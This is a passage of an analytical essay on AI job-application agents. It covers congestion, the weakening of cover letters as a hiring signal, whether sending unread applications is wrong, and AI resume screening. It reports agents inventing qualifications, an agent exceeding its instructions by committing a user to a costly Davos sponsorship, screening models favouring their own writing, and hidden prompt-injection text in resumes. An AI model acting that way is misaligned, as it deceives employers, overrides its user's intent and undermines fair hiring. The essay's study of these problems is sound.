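Now one person buys an agent and applies to all ten employers. The employers receive 505 applications and still read only 500. If they skip five at random, the person with the agent has about 9.9 applications read on average, almost twice as many as before, and the other 99 applicants have about 4.95 each. Each of those 99 loses only about a twentieth of a reading, which is too little to notice, but their combined loss equals the agent user's gain.

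The other 99 now have good reason to buy agents too. Once everyone applies to all ten employers, each employer receives 100 applications and reads 50. Each applicant is back to five readings, and half of the 1,000 applications go unread. Nobody can safely cut back alone, because an applicant who sends only five applications now gets about 2.5 readings.

So far the only loss is wasted effort, which matters little when software does the work. The harm is greater if people used to choose employers carefully. Suppose each person suits five of the ten employers and at first applied only to those, so that every application an employer read came from a suitable candidate. When everyone applies everywhere, only about half the applications an employer reads come from suitable candidates, so it sees 25 of them instead of 50. Each person still has five applications read, but about half of those are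 read by employers the person doesn't suit.

Employers can respond to mass applications by skimming them, closing the advertisement early or letting software do the first reading, but each of these makes it easier to miss a good candidate.

### How many applications employers receive

LinkedIn reported in 2025 that job applications had risen 45% in a year, according to Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2026). This is the broadest recent figure, but it is a total, so it doesn't show how many people were applying or how many jobs were open. Employers sort through "sometimes 250 or more" candidates for a single job, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *ai is killing the cover letter*.

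The most detailed academic figures come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short remote jobs and workers bid with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Using employers' clicks and the order of the applications on the page, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job in the first period and 17 in the second, so the share they considered fell by about 14 percentage points.

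Most of the growth in applications per job came from more people competing for each job. The number of different applicants, relative to the number of jobs, rose by about 76%, while the number of applications per applicant rose by only 23%. Many applicants were new to the site, and the share who had never won a job there rose from 71% to 84%. AI may have drawn some of them in by making it easier to bid, but people also turn to freelance sites when they can't find work elsewhere.

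A weak job market can cause congestion without any AI. If two of the ten employers in the example stop hiring and the 100 people still send five applications each, the other eight employers receive 25% more. Layoffs and longer searches increase the number further. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* describes a slowing American labor market at a time when an estimated third of ChatGPT users were reportedly using it to help with their job search. The total alone doesn't show how much of LinkedIn's 45% came from each cause. Finding out would require comparing people who started using an agent with similar people who didn't.

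Cui and colleagues come closest to such a comparison because they studied the launch of one tool on a known date. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans the AI Bid Writer, a button that wrote a proposal for a job in one click. The number of new jobs stayed steady around the launch, and they saw no large increase in applications. They suggest that the site's monthly limits on bids may be the reason. Although this is the cleanest test of whether AI raises the number of applications, its result may therefore not hold on sites without such limits.

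### What a tailored letter told employers

The evidence on signals is much stronger. A tailored letter works as a signal when it takes some applicants more effort than others. A programmer who understands the job can write a specific reply in two minutes, while one who doesn't has to study the advertisement first, and many won't bother. The letter helps the employer tell the two apart, even if the employer doesn't care about the letter itself.

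Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving most weight to signs that the worker had read and understood the job. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to pay attention to proposals, because workers who spent longer on them wrote more specific ones, and hired workers whose proposals had scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers took an average of only a minute and a half to read the advertisement and write the proposal.

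In the last months of the data, the same improvement was worth only $15, and the scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Proposals written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. AI-written proposals that took longer to write tended to score lower.

Cui and colleagues used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in important words between the proposal and the advertisement. Their data covered 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the AI Bid Writer launched to five months after. Using the tool raised the overlap by about 1.3 standard deviations. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change appeared within a month,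 too suddenly for a slow decline in the job market to explain it.

Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their proposals, compared with 70% for proposals written with the tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT on their own, which the researchers couldn't see. But employers couldn't see who had used AI either, so they had reason to discount every well-tailored proposal. Applicants who tailor their own letters now benefit less from the effort because others can do it quickly with AI.

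Workers with the tool may not have gained much. Access raised their chance of a callback by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive because it disappears under slightly different assumptions.

### Who loses when letters stop helping

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to evidence that is harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews on the site, grew by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a one-standard-deviation better reputation was worth the same to employers as a $28 lower price before ChatGPT and a $46 lower price afterward. This favors workers who already have a record. A thoughtful proposal now does less to help a newcomer make up for having no reviews.

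The total number of hires barely changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. That is reassuring about the market as a whole, but they didn't measure whether the same kinds of people got the jobs.

To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the site as it worked before ChatGPT. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a specific proposal, so they put more effort into it. The researchers used the hiring records to estimate how a worker's chance of winning a job depended on the price asked and the time spent on the proposal. By assuming that workers choose both to their own advantage, they could infer each worker's ability and the lowest price the worker would have accepted. They inferred from employers' choices how much employers would pay for ability. Finally, they simulated the same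 market with proposals that gave employers no information, leaving only price and visible facts such as reputation and country.

In the simulation, employers hired the top fifth of workers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers who also needed high pay. Without informative proposals, an employer can see that such a worker is expensive but not why. Reputation and the other visible facts don't solve this, because they account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average pay fell by 5% and workers were 4% worse off overall, while employers were slightly better off because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires.

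These results probably exaggerate what has happened so far, since the simulation removes the signal completely and real employers still gave it some weight. "Ability" here means whatever the proposals revealed and employers were willing to pay for, and nobody tested it directly. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out congestion because it keeps the number of applications fixed. Employers' small gain might vanish if they also had twice as much to read.

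### What recruiters can still see

Freelance coding is an unusual market, with short jobs and public reviews. In *Labor Market Signals*, a paper accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied applications for ordinary entry-level jobs. They recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company rated each letter without knowing who had used it.

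Letters written with ChatGPT scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher than those written without it, though the evidence is fairly weak. The gains were largest for the weakest letters and came mainly from better openings and closings. ChatGPT made no clear difference to motivation and clarity, which recruiters cared about most. Letters written with it had 39% fewer grammatical errors, but their longer words made them harder to read. Recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT, though such a small experiment might have missed a difference.

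In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each rated five of the letters. Those who knew only that ChatGPT had helped with some of them could identify which ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. Recruiters who were told exactly which letters had involved ChatGPT gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it, but didn't mark down the letters written with it. Strong writers who don't use ChatGPT could therefore gain from proving it, but an ordinary application gives them no way to do so. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used both experiments to model how graduates and employers find each other, and estimated that worse matches reduce the market's output by up to 0.8%.

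In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) also found a modest loss when they tested whether readers could recognize real experience. They asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, half of them in a field where the writer had worked and half in one where the writer hadn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then could use it to improve the text. Then 801 evaluators with relevant experience estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

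ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure. On the simplest measure, the average squared error, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The evaluators were not good at the task even without ChatGPT's effect. Across all the texts, they rated real experience as more than 60% likely for 36% of the writers who had it and 32% of those who didn't. AI can reduce accuracy less when it is already this low. Still, the evaluators offered to pay about 6% more for an independent check, such as a background investigation, when the writer had used ChatGPT.

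Cowgill and colleagues also show that AI can make screening more accurate. They treat a letter's quality as the sum of the writer's effort and expertise, help from AI, and luck. Suppose that without AI an experienced clerk's letter would score 7 and a beginner's 4. If AI adds one point to the clerk's letter and three to the beginner's, the gap shrinks from three points to one, and luck can easily hide it. If AI adds three points to the clerk's letter and one to the beginner's, the gap grows to five, and luck is less likely to hide it.

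In the experiments overall, AI helped beginners slightly more than experienced people. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, it helped experienced people more, and evaluators judged them more accurately. One likely reason is that experienced people know the English terms of their field, so they can give ChatGPT better instructions even if their general English is poor.

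The experiments by Cowgill and colleagues date from 2023, and the Dutch students used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2024. Current models write much better, so they may now improve the motivation section too. That would help the applicant but leave recruiters with even less information to judge applicants by.

### From AI-written letters to unreviewed applications

These studies all examined text written with AI, and none tested an agent that chooses jobs and submits applications nobody has read. The nearest evidence is how soon workers submitted proposals written with the AI Bid Writer. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted more than 75% of these proposals within a minute of clicking the button, and only about 5% after five minutes or more. Many of these workers probably read little of what they sent, though some may have read every word, since the proposals averaged 155 words and a quick reader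 can finish that in less than a minute.

The loss of the signal should carry over to unreviewed applications, because agents also make tailoring easy and employers can't tell their letters from ones that took effort. Unreviewed submission may also destroy a signal that survived in these studies. Most freelancers who bid for a job had picked it themselves and used one of a limited number of bids, so the bid showed some interest. An application sent under standing instructions shows only that the job passed a filter.

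The effect on congestion is harder to predict from this research, which probably understates it. Freelancers on the cheapest plan with the AI tool could send only 100 bids a month, while the agent in Loopcv's illustration sent 1,247 applications in a week. The studies also didn't count false claims. If unreviewed applications contain more of them, as the experiments on fabrication suggest, employers will have reason to doubt true claims too.

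When the same worker spent about three minutes longer between clicking the AI button and submitting an application, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is a large increase given that the average chance was 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because people probably spend longer on the jobs that suit them best.

### The case for cheap applications

Applying by hand was unfair to some applicants because it favored people who had free evenings, wrote easily and could fill in forms without difficulty. Someone who types slowly because of a disability may need an hour for a form that others finish in ten minutes, and a parent with two jobs may not have time for it at all. For these applicants, an agent removes an obstacle unrelated to how well they would do the job.

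Some evidence suggests that help with writing can benefit employers as well as applicants. On Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment, AI improved the weakest writing most. Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which software that corrected workers' writing helped them get hired without making employers less satisfied. Correcting a payroll clerk's spelling, for example, helps the employer if the errors were hiding good skills.

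The signal that employers lost was mainly evidence that a worker had paid attention to their particular job, which had predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert scored customization separately from general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers clearly favored customized proposals and showed no measurable preference for the general qualities.

Shahidi and colleagues make a broader case for agents. A person can compare only a few dozen jobs, while an agent can compare thousands and might find a suitable one the person would have missed. Under rules agreed in advance, an agent could also ask about maternity leave without revealing to the employer which applicant wanted to know.

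Their most ambitious idea is to replace ordinary applications with a matching system called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the employers, and each employer ranks the applicants. Every applicant first goes to their top choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the ones it ranks highest, up to the number it has room for, and rejects the rest. Those rejected go to their next choice, and an employer may drop someone it was keeping for someone it ranks higher. This continues until no rejected applicant has another employer to try. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got, and applicants can't gain by misstating their preferences.

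Few job markets use such a system, because nobody wants to rank thousands of jobs by hand. An agent could do the ranking from a conversation about what the person wants. The system would also remove much of the reason for mass applications, since an applicant can rank only one employer first. The proposal is untested, however, and requires employers and applicants to join the same system. Agents that send more applications through today's job boards bring none of these benefits, and Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that customized letters that take little effort to produce may flood employers.

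Disability and lack of time are strong reasons to let an agent help with each application, but weaker reasons to let it send an unlimited number. Someone who struggles with forms benefits a great deal when an agent completes ten good applications, but if it sends 1,000, other people who struggle with forms are among those whose applications go unread.

### Limits, fees and scarce ways to show interest

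In the example with 100 people, a limit of five applications each would solve the problem. Nobody could gain by sending more, and employers could again read every application they received. Applicants would also have to choose where to apply, so each application would be some evidence of interest in the job.

Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can send, but it sells higher limits. At the time of the study by Cui and colleagues, free members could send 6 bids a month, members who paid $4.99 could send 50, and those who paid $8.95 could send 100. Workers on plans that included the AI tool, which started at $8.95, sent 85% of all bids, and the average job still drew 51 bids. Galdin and Silbert found that applications per job doubled on the same site, mostly because more people were applying, which a limit per person can't prevent. Congestion might well have been worse without the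 limits, but nobody has compared the site with and without them.

A limit on one site also does little against an agent that uses thirty sites. A market-wide limit would require sites to share a count of each person's applications, which would raise privacy problems. Even on a single site, people can get around a limit by opening extra accounts. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect that sites will need better ways to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

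A fee puts the cost on the people who cause it. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to a Cloudflare service that lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. They expect sites to add similar charges or limits but don't test how well these would work for job applications. If every job site charged $1.50 per application, the clerk's 45 applications would cost $67.50, while 1,247 in a week would cost about $1,870. That would stop most mass applications, but $67.50 is a lot for someone who has just lost a job, and a well-paid applicant could easily afford the fee. On Freelancer.com, moving from 50 bids a month to 100 costs only about 8 cents per extra bid, too little to make most people hesitate.

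A third approach lets people apply widely but limits how many applications they can mark as favorites. Suppose all 100 people apply to all ten employers, and each may mark two applications. If the marks spread evenly, each employer receives 20 marked applications and 80 others. It reads the marked ones first and has time for 30 of the rest. Each person's application is still read by five employers on average, but those five now always include the two they most want to work for. The limit makes a mark more credible than a sentence like "you are my first choice," which an agent can write to 500 employers.

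Marks show interest but not ability, so they can't replace everything that a good letter used to do. They also work less well when everybody wants the same job. If 70 people mark a popular employer that can read only 50 applications, the other 20 have wasted a mark that a less popular employer would have noticed.

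## Whether it is wrong to send an application one has not read

Suppose the clerk's agent sends 45 applications, all for suitable jobs, and the clerk reads none of them. The clerk may have done something wrong, even though the objections to mass applications hardly apply, since 45 applications are too few to overwhelm anybody.

The arguments against unreviewed submission mostly support a duty of care, which would require the clerk to take reasonable steps to make sure that each application is true, rather than a duty to read each one before it goes out. A clerk who reads an application, notices a false claim about Workday and leaves it in has broken the duty of care. If the clerk's agent can only copy sentences the clerk has already checked, the clerk may have taken reasonable care without reading the finished application. With today's agents, though, reasonable care often requires reading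 each application.

### Whose statements they are

According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, an influential view holds that asserting something means committing oneself to its truth. People can take on commitments without choosing the words, so on this view the clerk can be the one making the claims even though the agent wrote them. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that the speaker owes this commitment to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, you owe that friend the truth and a good reason for believing it. The clerk owes the same to an employer who reads "two years of Workday".

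Ludwig explains in *Proxy Assertion* that a spokesperson's words commit the person they speak for, just as if that person had spoken, provided the person authorized the spokesperson beforehand. This holds even if the person is asleep, unconscious or dead when the spokesperson speaks.

On Ludwig's account, however, the audience has to know that a spokesperson is speaking, and most AI-written applications don't meet this condition. Listeners who know this can allow for the spokesperson's own choice of words, and the person represented can disavow anything that went beyond the instructions. When Sean Spicer, President Trump's spokesman, said in 2017 that even Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons, people didn't treat his remark as the administration's position.

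An employer can't make the same allowance for a letter written in the first person and signed with the clerk's name. Paterson argues that the speaker of a statement is whoever is responsible for it, whether or not they intended what it says. On that view, the clerk can be the speaker of a sentence they have never seen. An openly labelled AI "twin" would meet Ludwig's condition.

Approving every sentence in advance also helps with the attestation. An instruction given weeks earlier can authorize the agent to tick the box, much as a power of attorney lets someone else sign the papers for a house sale. But a clerk who declares that an application is "true to the best of my knowledge" also claims to know something about its contents, which the clerk would know from having approved the sentences but not from authorizing the tick. If the form says "I have read this application", advance approval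 isn't enough, and the clerk has to read the application itself.

### Indifference to truth

One argument against sending an application unread is that an application is supposed to be an honest attempt to describe the applicant, and someone who doesn't read it hasn't tried to find out whether the description is accurate. On this view, presenting statements as accurate without caring whether they are misleads the people who rely on them, even if every statement is true.

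The last step comes from Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). Liars have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while bullshitters, as Frankfurt uses the word, pay no attention to it and hide their lack of interest. What they say may be true, just as a counterfeit may be a perfect copy, because the fault lies in how they produced it. Bullshit can also be carefully written. Some of Frankfurt's clearest cases come from advertising and public relations, where skilled people work hard to get every word right, so a beautifully tailored cover letter could be bullshit too.

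Frankfurt also thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know too little about. Applicants often have to do this in cover letters. If the clerk has never heard of a company, a letter saying that the clerk has long admired it is false, however much the agent knows about it. Checking the clerk's profile can't make the claim true. The clerk has to learn about the job before any statement about wanting it can be true.

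One reply is that employers expect some empty enthusiasm. Frankfurt doesn't count "bull sessions" as bullshit, because everyone in these conversations understands that people may not mean what they say, so nobody is pretending. That may excuse "I am thrilled to apply", but not a specific reason for wanting the job, since employers have treated specific, tailored letters as evidence.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that applicants who don't read their applications don't care whether they are true. One clerk might spend a weekend writing an accurate work history, forbid the agent to add to it and test the agent on ten advertisements. Another might upload an old resume and start the agent. Neither reads the applications, but only the second is indifferent to whether they are true. Frankfurt similarly distinguishes making a careless mistake from "not even trying". A third clerk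 might read every application and keep the inventions that sound impressive, which is worse than what either of the others did. So the argument shows that the second clerk acted wrongly, but not that applicants have a duty to read what they send.

### Whether anyone is to blame for a false claim

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and control what they do. Some machines change their own behavior as they learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machines will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed in such cases, and calls this a responsibility gap.

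A job-search agent might create a similar gap in responsibility. Suppose it invents a payroll qualification in the clerk's application. The clerk didn't know about the claim, the developer couldn't have predicted that specific claim, and software can't take the blame. The employer has received a false statement that nobody knowingly made. Sending applications unread is wrong if it is wrong to create situations where nobody is responsible for such statements.

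The clerk is responsible for an invented sentence, even without having predicted it, if they knew or could easily have found out that such agents often invent things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin. They also say that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a collision that they could no longer prevent.

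Matthias considers having a person check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a machine that diagnoses cancer, because hospitals would use the machine precisely where no expert was available. Job seekers, however, are the experts on their own work histories, and the clerk was available to check the application but chose not to. In most cases, then, there is no responsibility gap, because the clerk hasn't lied but is responsible for failing to check.

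Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which nobody both understands a system and feels responsible for using it. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A similar gap could well occur with job applications. A company that sells a job-search agent may know how often it fabricates information, while a first-time user knows only that it is supposed to save time. In that case, much of the blame belongs with the seller. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers have a duty not to make a system unduly hard for users to check, and a seller could meet that duty by publishing fabrication rates and highlighting every change to a resume.

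They think control depends more on whether the system would have acted differently if the relevant facts had been different than on whether a person approved each act. They mention an image classifier that often told wolves from huskies correctly, but only by detecting snow in the background. In their view, control doesn't require a person to approve every act, and approval isn't enough if the person presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. A clerk who accepts forty waiting applications with one click has no more control than that.

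An agent that copies requirements from the advertisement into the resume has the same defect. Its claims will be true if the clerk happens to meet the requirements, but whether to trust them depends on whether the application would still mention Workday if the clerk had never used it. Takano's trap requirements tested almost exactly this, and even the newer model claimed to meet some of them, so nobody should trust an unread resume yet.

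*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument that people should work with agents instead of leaving them to run alone. Zou and colleagues argue that models still invent things and misread vague instructions, that existing law doesn't hold agents themselves accountable, and that keeping a person involved makes it clearer who is responsible. The last point adds little here, because the applicant's name is already on the form. The other two apply, but how much they matter depends on how often agents make mistakes, and Zou and colleagues limit their position to the present stage of development. They also note that researchers seldom measure how much work oversight creates for people. Their arguments therefore support checking in proportion to the risk, with less checking as agents improve.

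### The recruiter's half-minute

Another objection is that applicants who send an unread application expect a stranger, who never agreed to this, to spend four minutes reading something they wouldn't take the time to read themselves.

Employers invite applications and must expect some of them to be poor, which partly defends sending one that the applicant hasn't read. But a job advertisement invites people who might want the job, not everyone whose software found a matching keyword. Similarly, people who sell a house expect some viewers who won't buy, but they would have reason to object to someone who booked a viewing at every house in town and planned to decide later which ones to attend.

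Defenders of unreviewed submission can also fairly say that a single accurate application does negligible harm, because it takes a recruiter perhaps half a minute and lowers each rival's chances by too little to notice. But someone who gives an agent a standing instruction is deciding to send hundreds. At half a minute each, the 1,247 weekly applications in Loopcv's illustration would take up more than ten hours of recruiters' time. The harm is harder to notice when it is spread over many people, but it is no smaller. The defense also does not cover false claims, because a single invented qualification can deprive another applicant of the job.

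The objection about recruiters' time is sound when someone sends large numbers of applications or applies for jobs they wouldn't take. It doesn't show that the sender must read each application, since an application takes the recruiter the same half-minute whether or not the sender has read it. Requiring senders to read them would limit the numbers, because at four minutes each nobody could read 1,247 applications in a normal working week, but a daily limit would be simpler.

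### Employers reject people unread

Many job seekers feel that employers have no right to complain about automated applications, because employers automated their side of hiring first. Fernández de Valderrama presents career-ops as an answer to companies that filter people with AI: "I just gave candidates AI to choose companies." In his view, recruiters had software to help them for nearly a decade while candidates had nothing.

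This is a convincing argument for giving both sides good tools. It gives applicants a reason to use AI to find jobs, compare them and draft letters. It doesn't show that they may send the results unread, and Fernández de Valderrama himself doesn't think they may.

It is also a convincing argument that an employer's lack of effort justifies less effort from applicants. If a rule may reject the clerk within a second, it is unreasonable to expect the clerk to spend an hour on an original letter. But the clerk can save that hour by sending a short application that is still accurate.

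The argument is much weaker as an excuse for careless claims. An employer that rejects applications unread may be hypocritical if it complains that applicants haven't read them either, but that doesn't make sending them right. An automatic rejection also needn't say anything false, whereas an application the clerk hasn't read may misstate the clerk's qualifications. The parallel is closer if the rejection email says "after careful consideration" and nobody considered anything, but the employer's false statement still doesn't justify one from the clerk. The excuse would also cover only employers that reject applications unread, and the agent doesn't check for this, so its next application may go to a small firm whose owner reads every letter.

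The excuse also leaves out the other applicants. In the earlier example with ten employers, extra applications displaced other people's without giving any employer more to read. So a clerk who floods an employer with applications in retaliation may hardly affect it, while the person harmed is another job seeker who has never rejected anybody.

Every application competes with others, and there is nothing wrong with that. A clerk who wants the job and describes themselves honestly has as good a claim to the recruiter's attention as anyone else. That claim is much weaker if the clerk would turn the job down or the resume includes an invented qualification. Unread applications are more likely to have these faults because nobody has checked for them. When an application has one of them, the employer's behavior can't excuse what the clerk has done to the other applicant.

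### What a human assistant knows

People have long let others write for them. Secretaries answer letters, and careers advisers rewrite resumes. Job seekers also send the same form letter to fifty firms. If these practices are acceptable, it may seem arbitrary to object when software does the work.

Form letters are the easier case because the sender has read the letter once and every copy says the same thing. They are a good precedent for an agent that reuses approved text, but not for one that writes something new each time.

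A human assistant also writes new things, so the comparison depends on what the assistant knows. A competent assistant who has never met the clerk and has only the resume still knows that changing "basic Excel" to "advanced Excel" would be a lie, and that the clerk can quickly settle any doubt. Models often write the application without checking such doubts with the clerk.

A human assistant can also share the blame. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, argues that only an agent capable of acting intentionally can be someone's proxy. An estate agent who knowingly helps to sell a defective house shares the blame with the seller. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage the dog does, but the dog isn't the owner's proxy, because nobody can authorize it to do anything. Philosophers disagree about whether software can share blame as a proxy does. Löhr thinks it may be best to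 attribute responsibility for a chatbot's statements to the chatbot, although this would require a broader concept of responsibility. Either way, a job-search agent can't lose its job or pay compensation, so the prospect of blame gives it no reason to be careful. The user and the agent's seller have to bear the share of blame that a human assistant would.

Even hiring a person wouldn't remove the clerk's duty of care. Garcia-Godinez points out that nobody can authorize a proxy to do what they have no right to do, which would include making false claims to an employer. A proxy who goes beyond their instructions is mainly responsible for the result, but the person who failed to supervise them may be responsible too. Few people would accept "I didn't read it" as an excuse if the clerk hired an assistant known to have put false claims in most of their previous letters, which is roughly the record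 of agents working without safeguards.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report of an AI agent that far exceeded its instructions. Sebastian Heyneman had asked it to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. A human assistant would very likely have waited until morning to ask him. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

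Yao thinks the important question in such cases is whether the commitment was part of a plan the user shared or a step the agent chose and never showed the user. An invented qualification is usually the second. The clerk asked for a better match with the advertisement, and the agent got it by adding a certificate. That is a reason not to call the clerk a liar, but the employer will still expect a clerk with the certificate, just as the Davos organizers expected their money.

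The comparison with a human assistant therefore supports delegating to an agent that detects when it lacks information and stops to ask, but not yet to one that writes freely and sends the result.

### When care requires reading

Applicants can fairly say that how much effort they put into a job search is up to them. Applying is unpaid, often tedious and usually unsuccessful, and nobody owes an employer more work than an honest application takes. This is a good argument against a duty to read the application for its own sake. Under such a duty, someone applying for warehouse work in a country whose language they can't read couldn't use an agent at all. If they had a duty of care instead, they could ask a friend to check the application or have a separate program translate it back into their own language.

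An applicant's right to save effort is limited, though, because if they don't check the facts, someone else has to check them or suffer from the mistakes. Checking is far easier for the applicant, who knows from memory what the employer would have to telephone former colleagues to learn.

How much care is reasonable depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it could do and how hard it is to prevent. When an agent writes new text for every job, errors are likely, and the clerk can find many of them in a few minutes. With such an agent, reasonable care currently means reading at least everything it has changed or added. A clerk who skips this is at fault even if the application is accurate, just as a driver who runs a red light is at fault even if no one is hit.

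Reading an application before sending it isn't always enough to catch its errors. Yao describes *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Reading the brief more closely might not have exposed them, because invented decisions can look just like real ones, so the lawyers needed to look them up. Similarly, an applicant who can't remember when a certificate expires has to find the certificate to check the date.

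If the agent can only copy from sentences the clerk has approved, the clerk can do most of the checking once and repeat it when the facts change. The clerk still has to choose the employers, or at least learn enough about each one to know that the application is sincere. Applications for more dangerous work need more care. A nurse whose application states which drugs they are qualified to administer should read that line every time, even if the agent has copied it correctly for months.

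## What employers can hand to machines: screening, interviewing and deciding

An applicant can check an agent's work from memory, but a recruiter can't do that with a machine's ranking of 200 strangers. Recruiters also find out about only some of the machine's mistakes. Someone will probably notice at the interview if the machine passed an unsuitable person, but a suitable person it rejects applies elsewhere, and the employer never learns what it missed. An employer can therefore automate a step more safely when a person will later see the result.

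### Screening resumes

Recruiters who read every resume themselves are a fairly low standard for software to beat. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with recruiters' own screening. But one good result doesn't show that other software will do as well, and language models seem weakest at the part of screening that takes judgment. A model can easily check whether the payroll clerk lists a qualification, but the weak results that Yang and colleagues got on real hiring records suggest that judging whether the clerk suits the job is harder.

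A model may also favor a resume for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models prefer their own writing. The study used 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were common. Each model rewrote the summary at the top of the resume, then compared its version with the original summary of the same person and chose the one it judged stronger.

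Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and other features, so that a model wouldn't seem biased just because it wrote better. Most of the large models still chose their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose resumes were written by the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If the clerk's own resume had a 10% chance, a version written by the employer's model would have about a 12% to 16% chance. The gap was widest in business fields such as accounting and sales.

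The effect on real shortlists is probably smaller. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and they saw only two summaries and no job advertisement, so they had little to judge except style. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own summaries over those by a Llama model, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference for its own over another model's. People who had used no model were the most clearly disadvantaged.

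Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who had written the resume or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. Even a 63% reduction would still leave about 30 points of an 82-point gap. An employer could probably avoid more of the problem by asking the model whether a resume shows two years of payroll work, instead of which of two resumes is stronger. But that question wouldn't catch an agent that had invented the two years. A few applicants also try to influence the software directly. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 1% of nearly 200,000 real resumes contained hidden text meant to sway it.

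### When reviewers adopt a biased ranking

Employers often answer such worries by having a person review the ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's resume was for a different kind of job. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and heritage groups indicated their race.

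Participants did the first round alone. In the later rounds, they also saw recommendations that seemed to come from an AI system, though the researchers had set how biased these were. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one racial group by choosing two people from it and one from the other.

Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants favored White candidates about as often as other candidates. When the recommendations moderately favored one group, participants' choices shifted about as far in the same direction. When the bias was extreme, they followed it only slightly less closely. For well-paid jobs, they favored White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them. According to HR Dive, Wilson concluded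 that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious.

However, the participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant losing a better one, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once. A person who sees one list with two White candidates at the top can't tell whether the software is biased or those two happened to be the best. To find a pattern, someone has to count the results across many lists.

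Professional recruiters might do better, although participants with hiring experience did not clearly differ from the rest. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before they began. The test appeared to shift choices by about 13% toward candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports bias training.

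### When reviewers correct one

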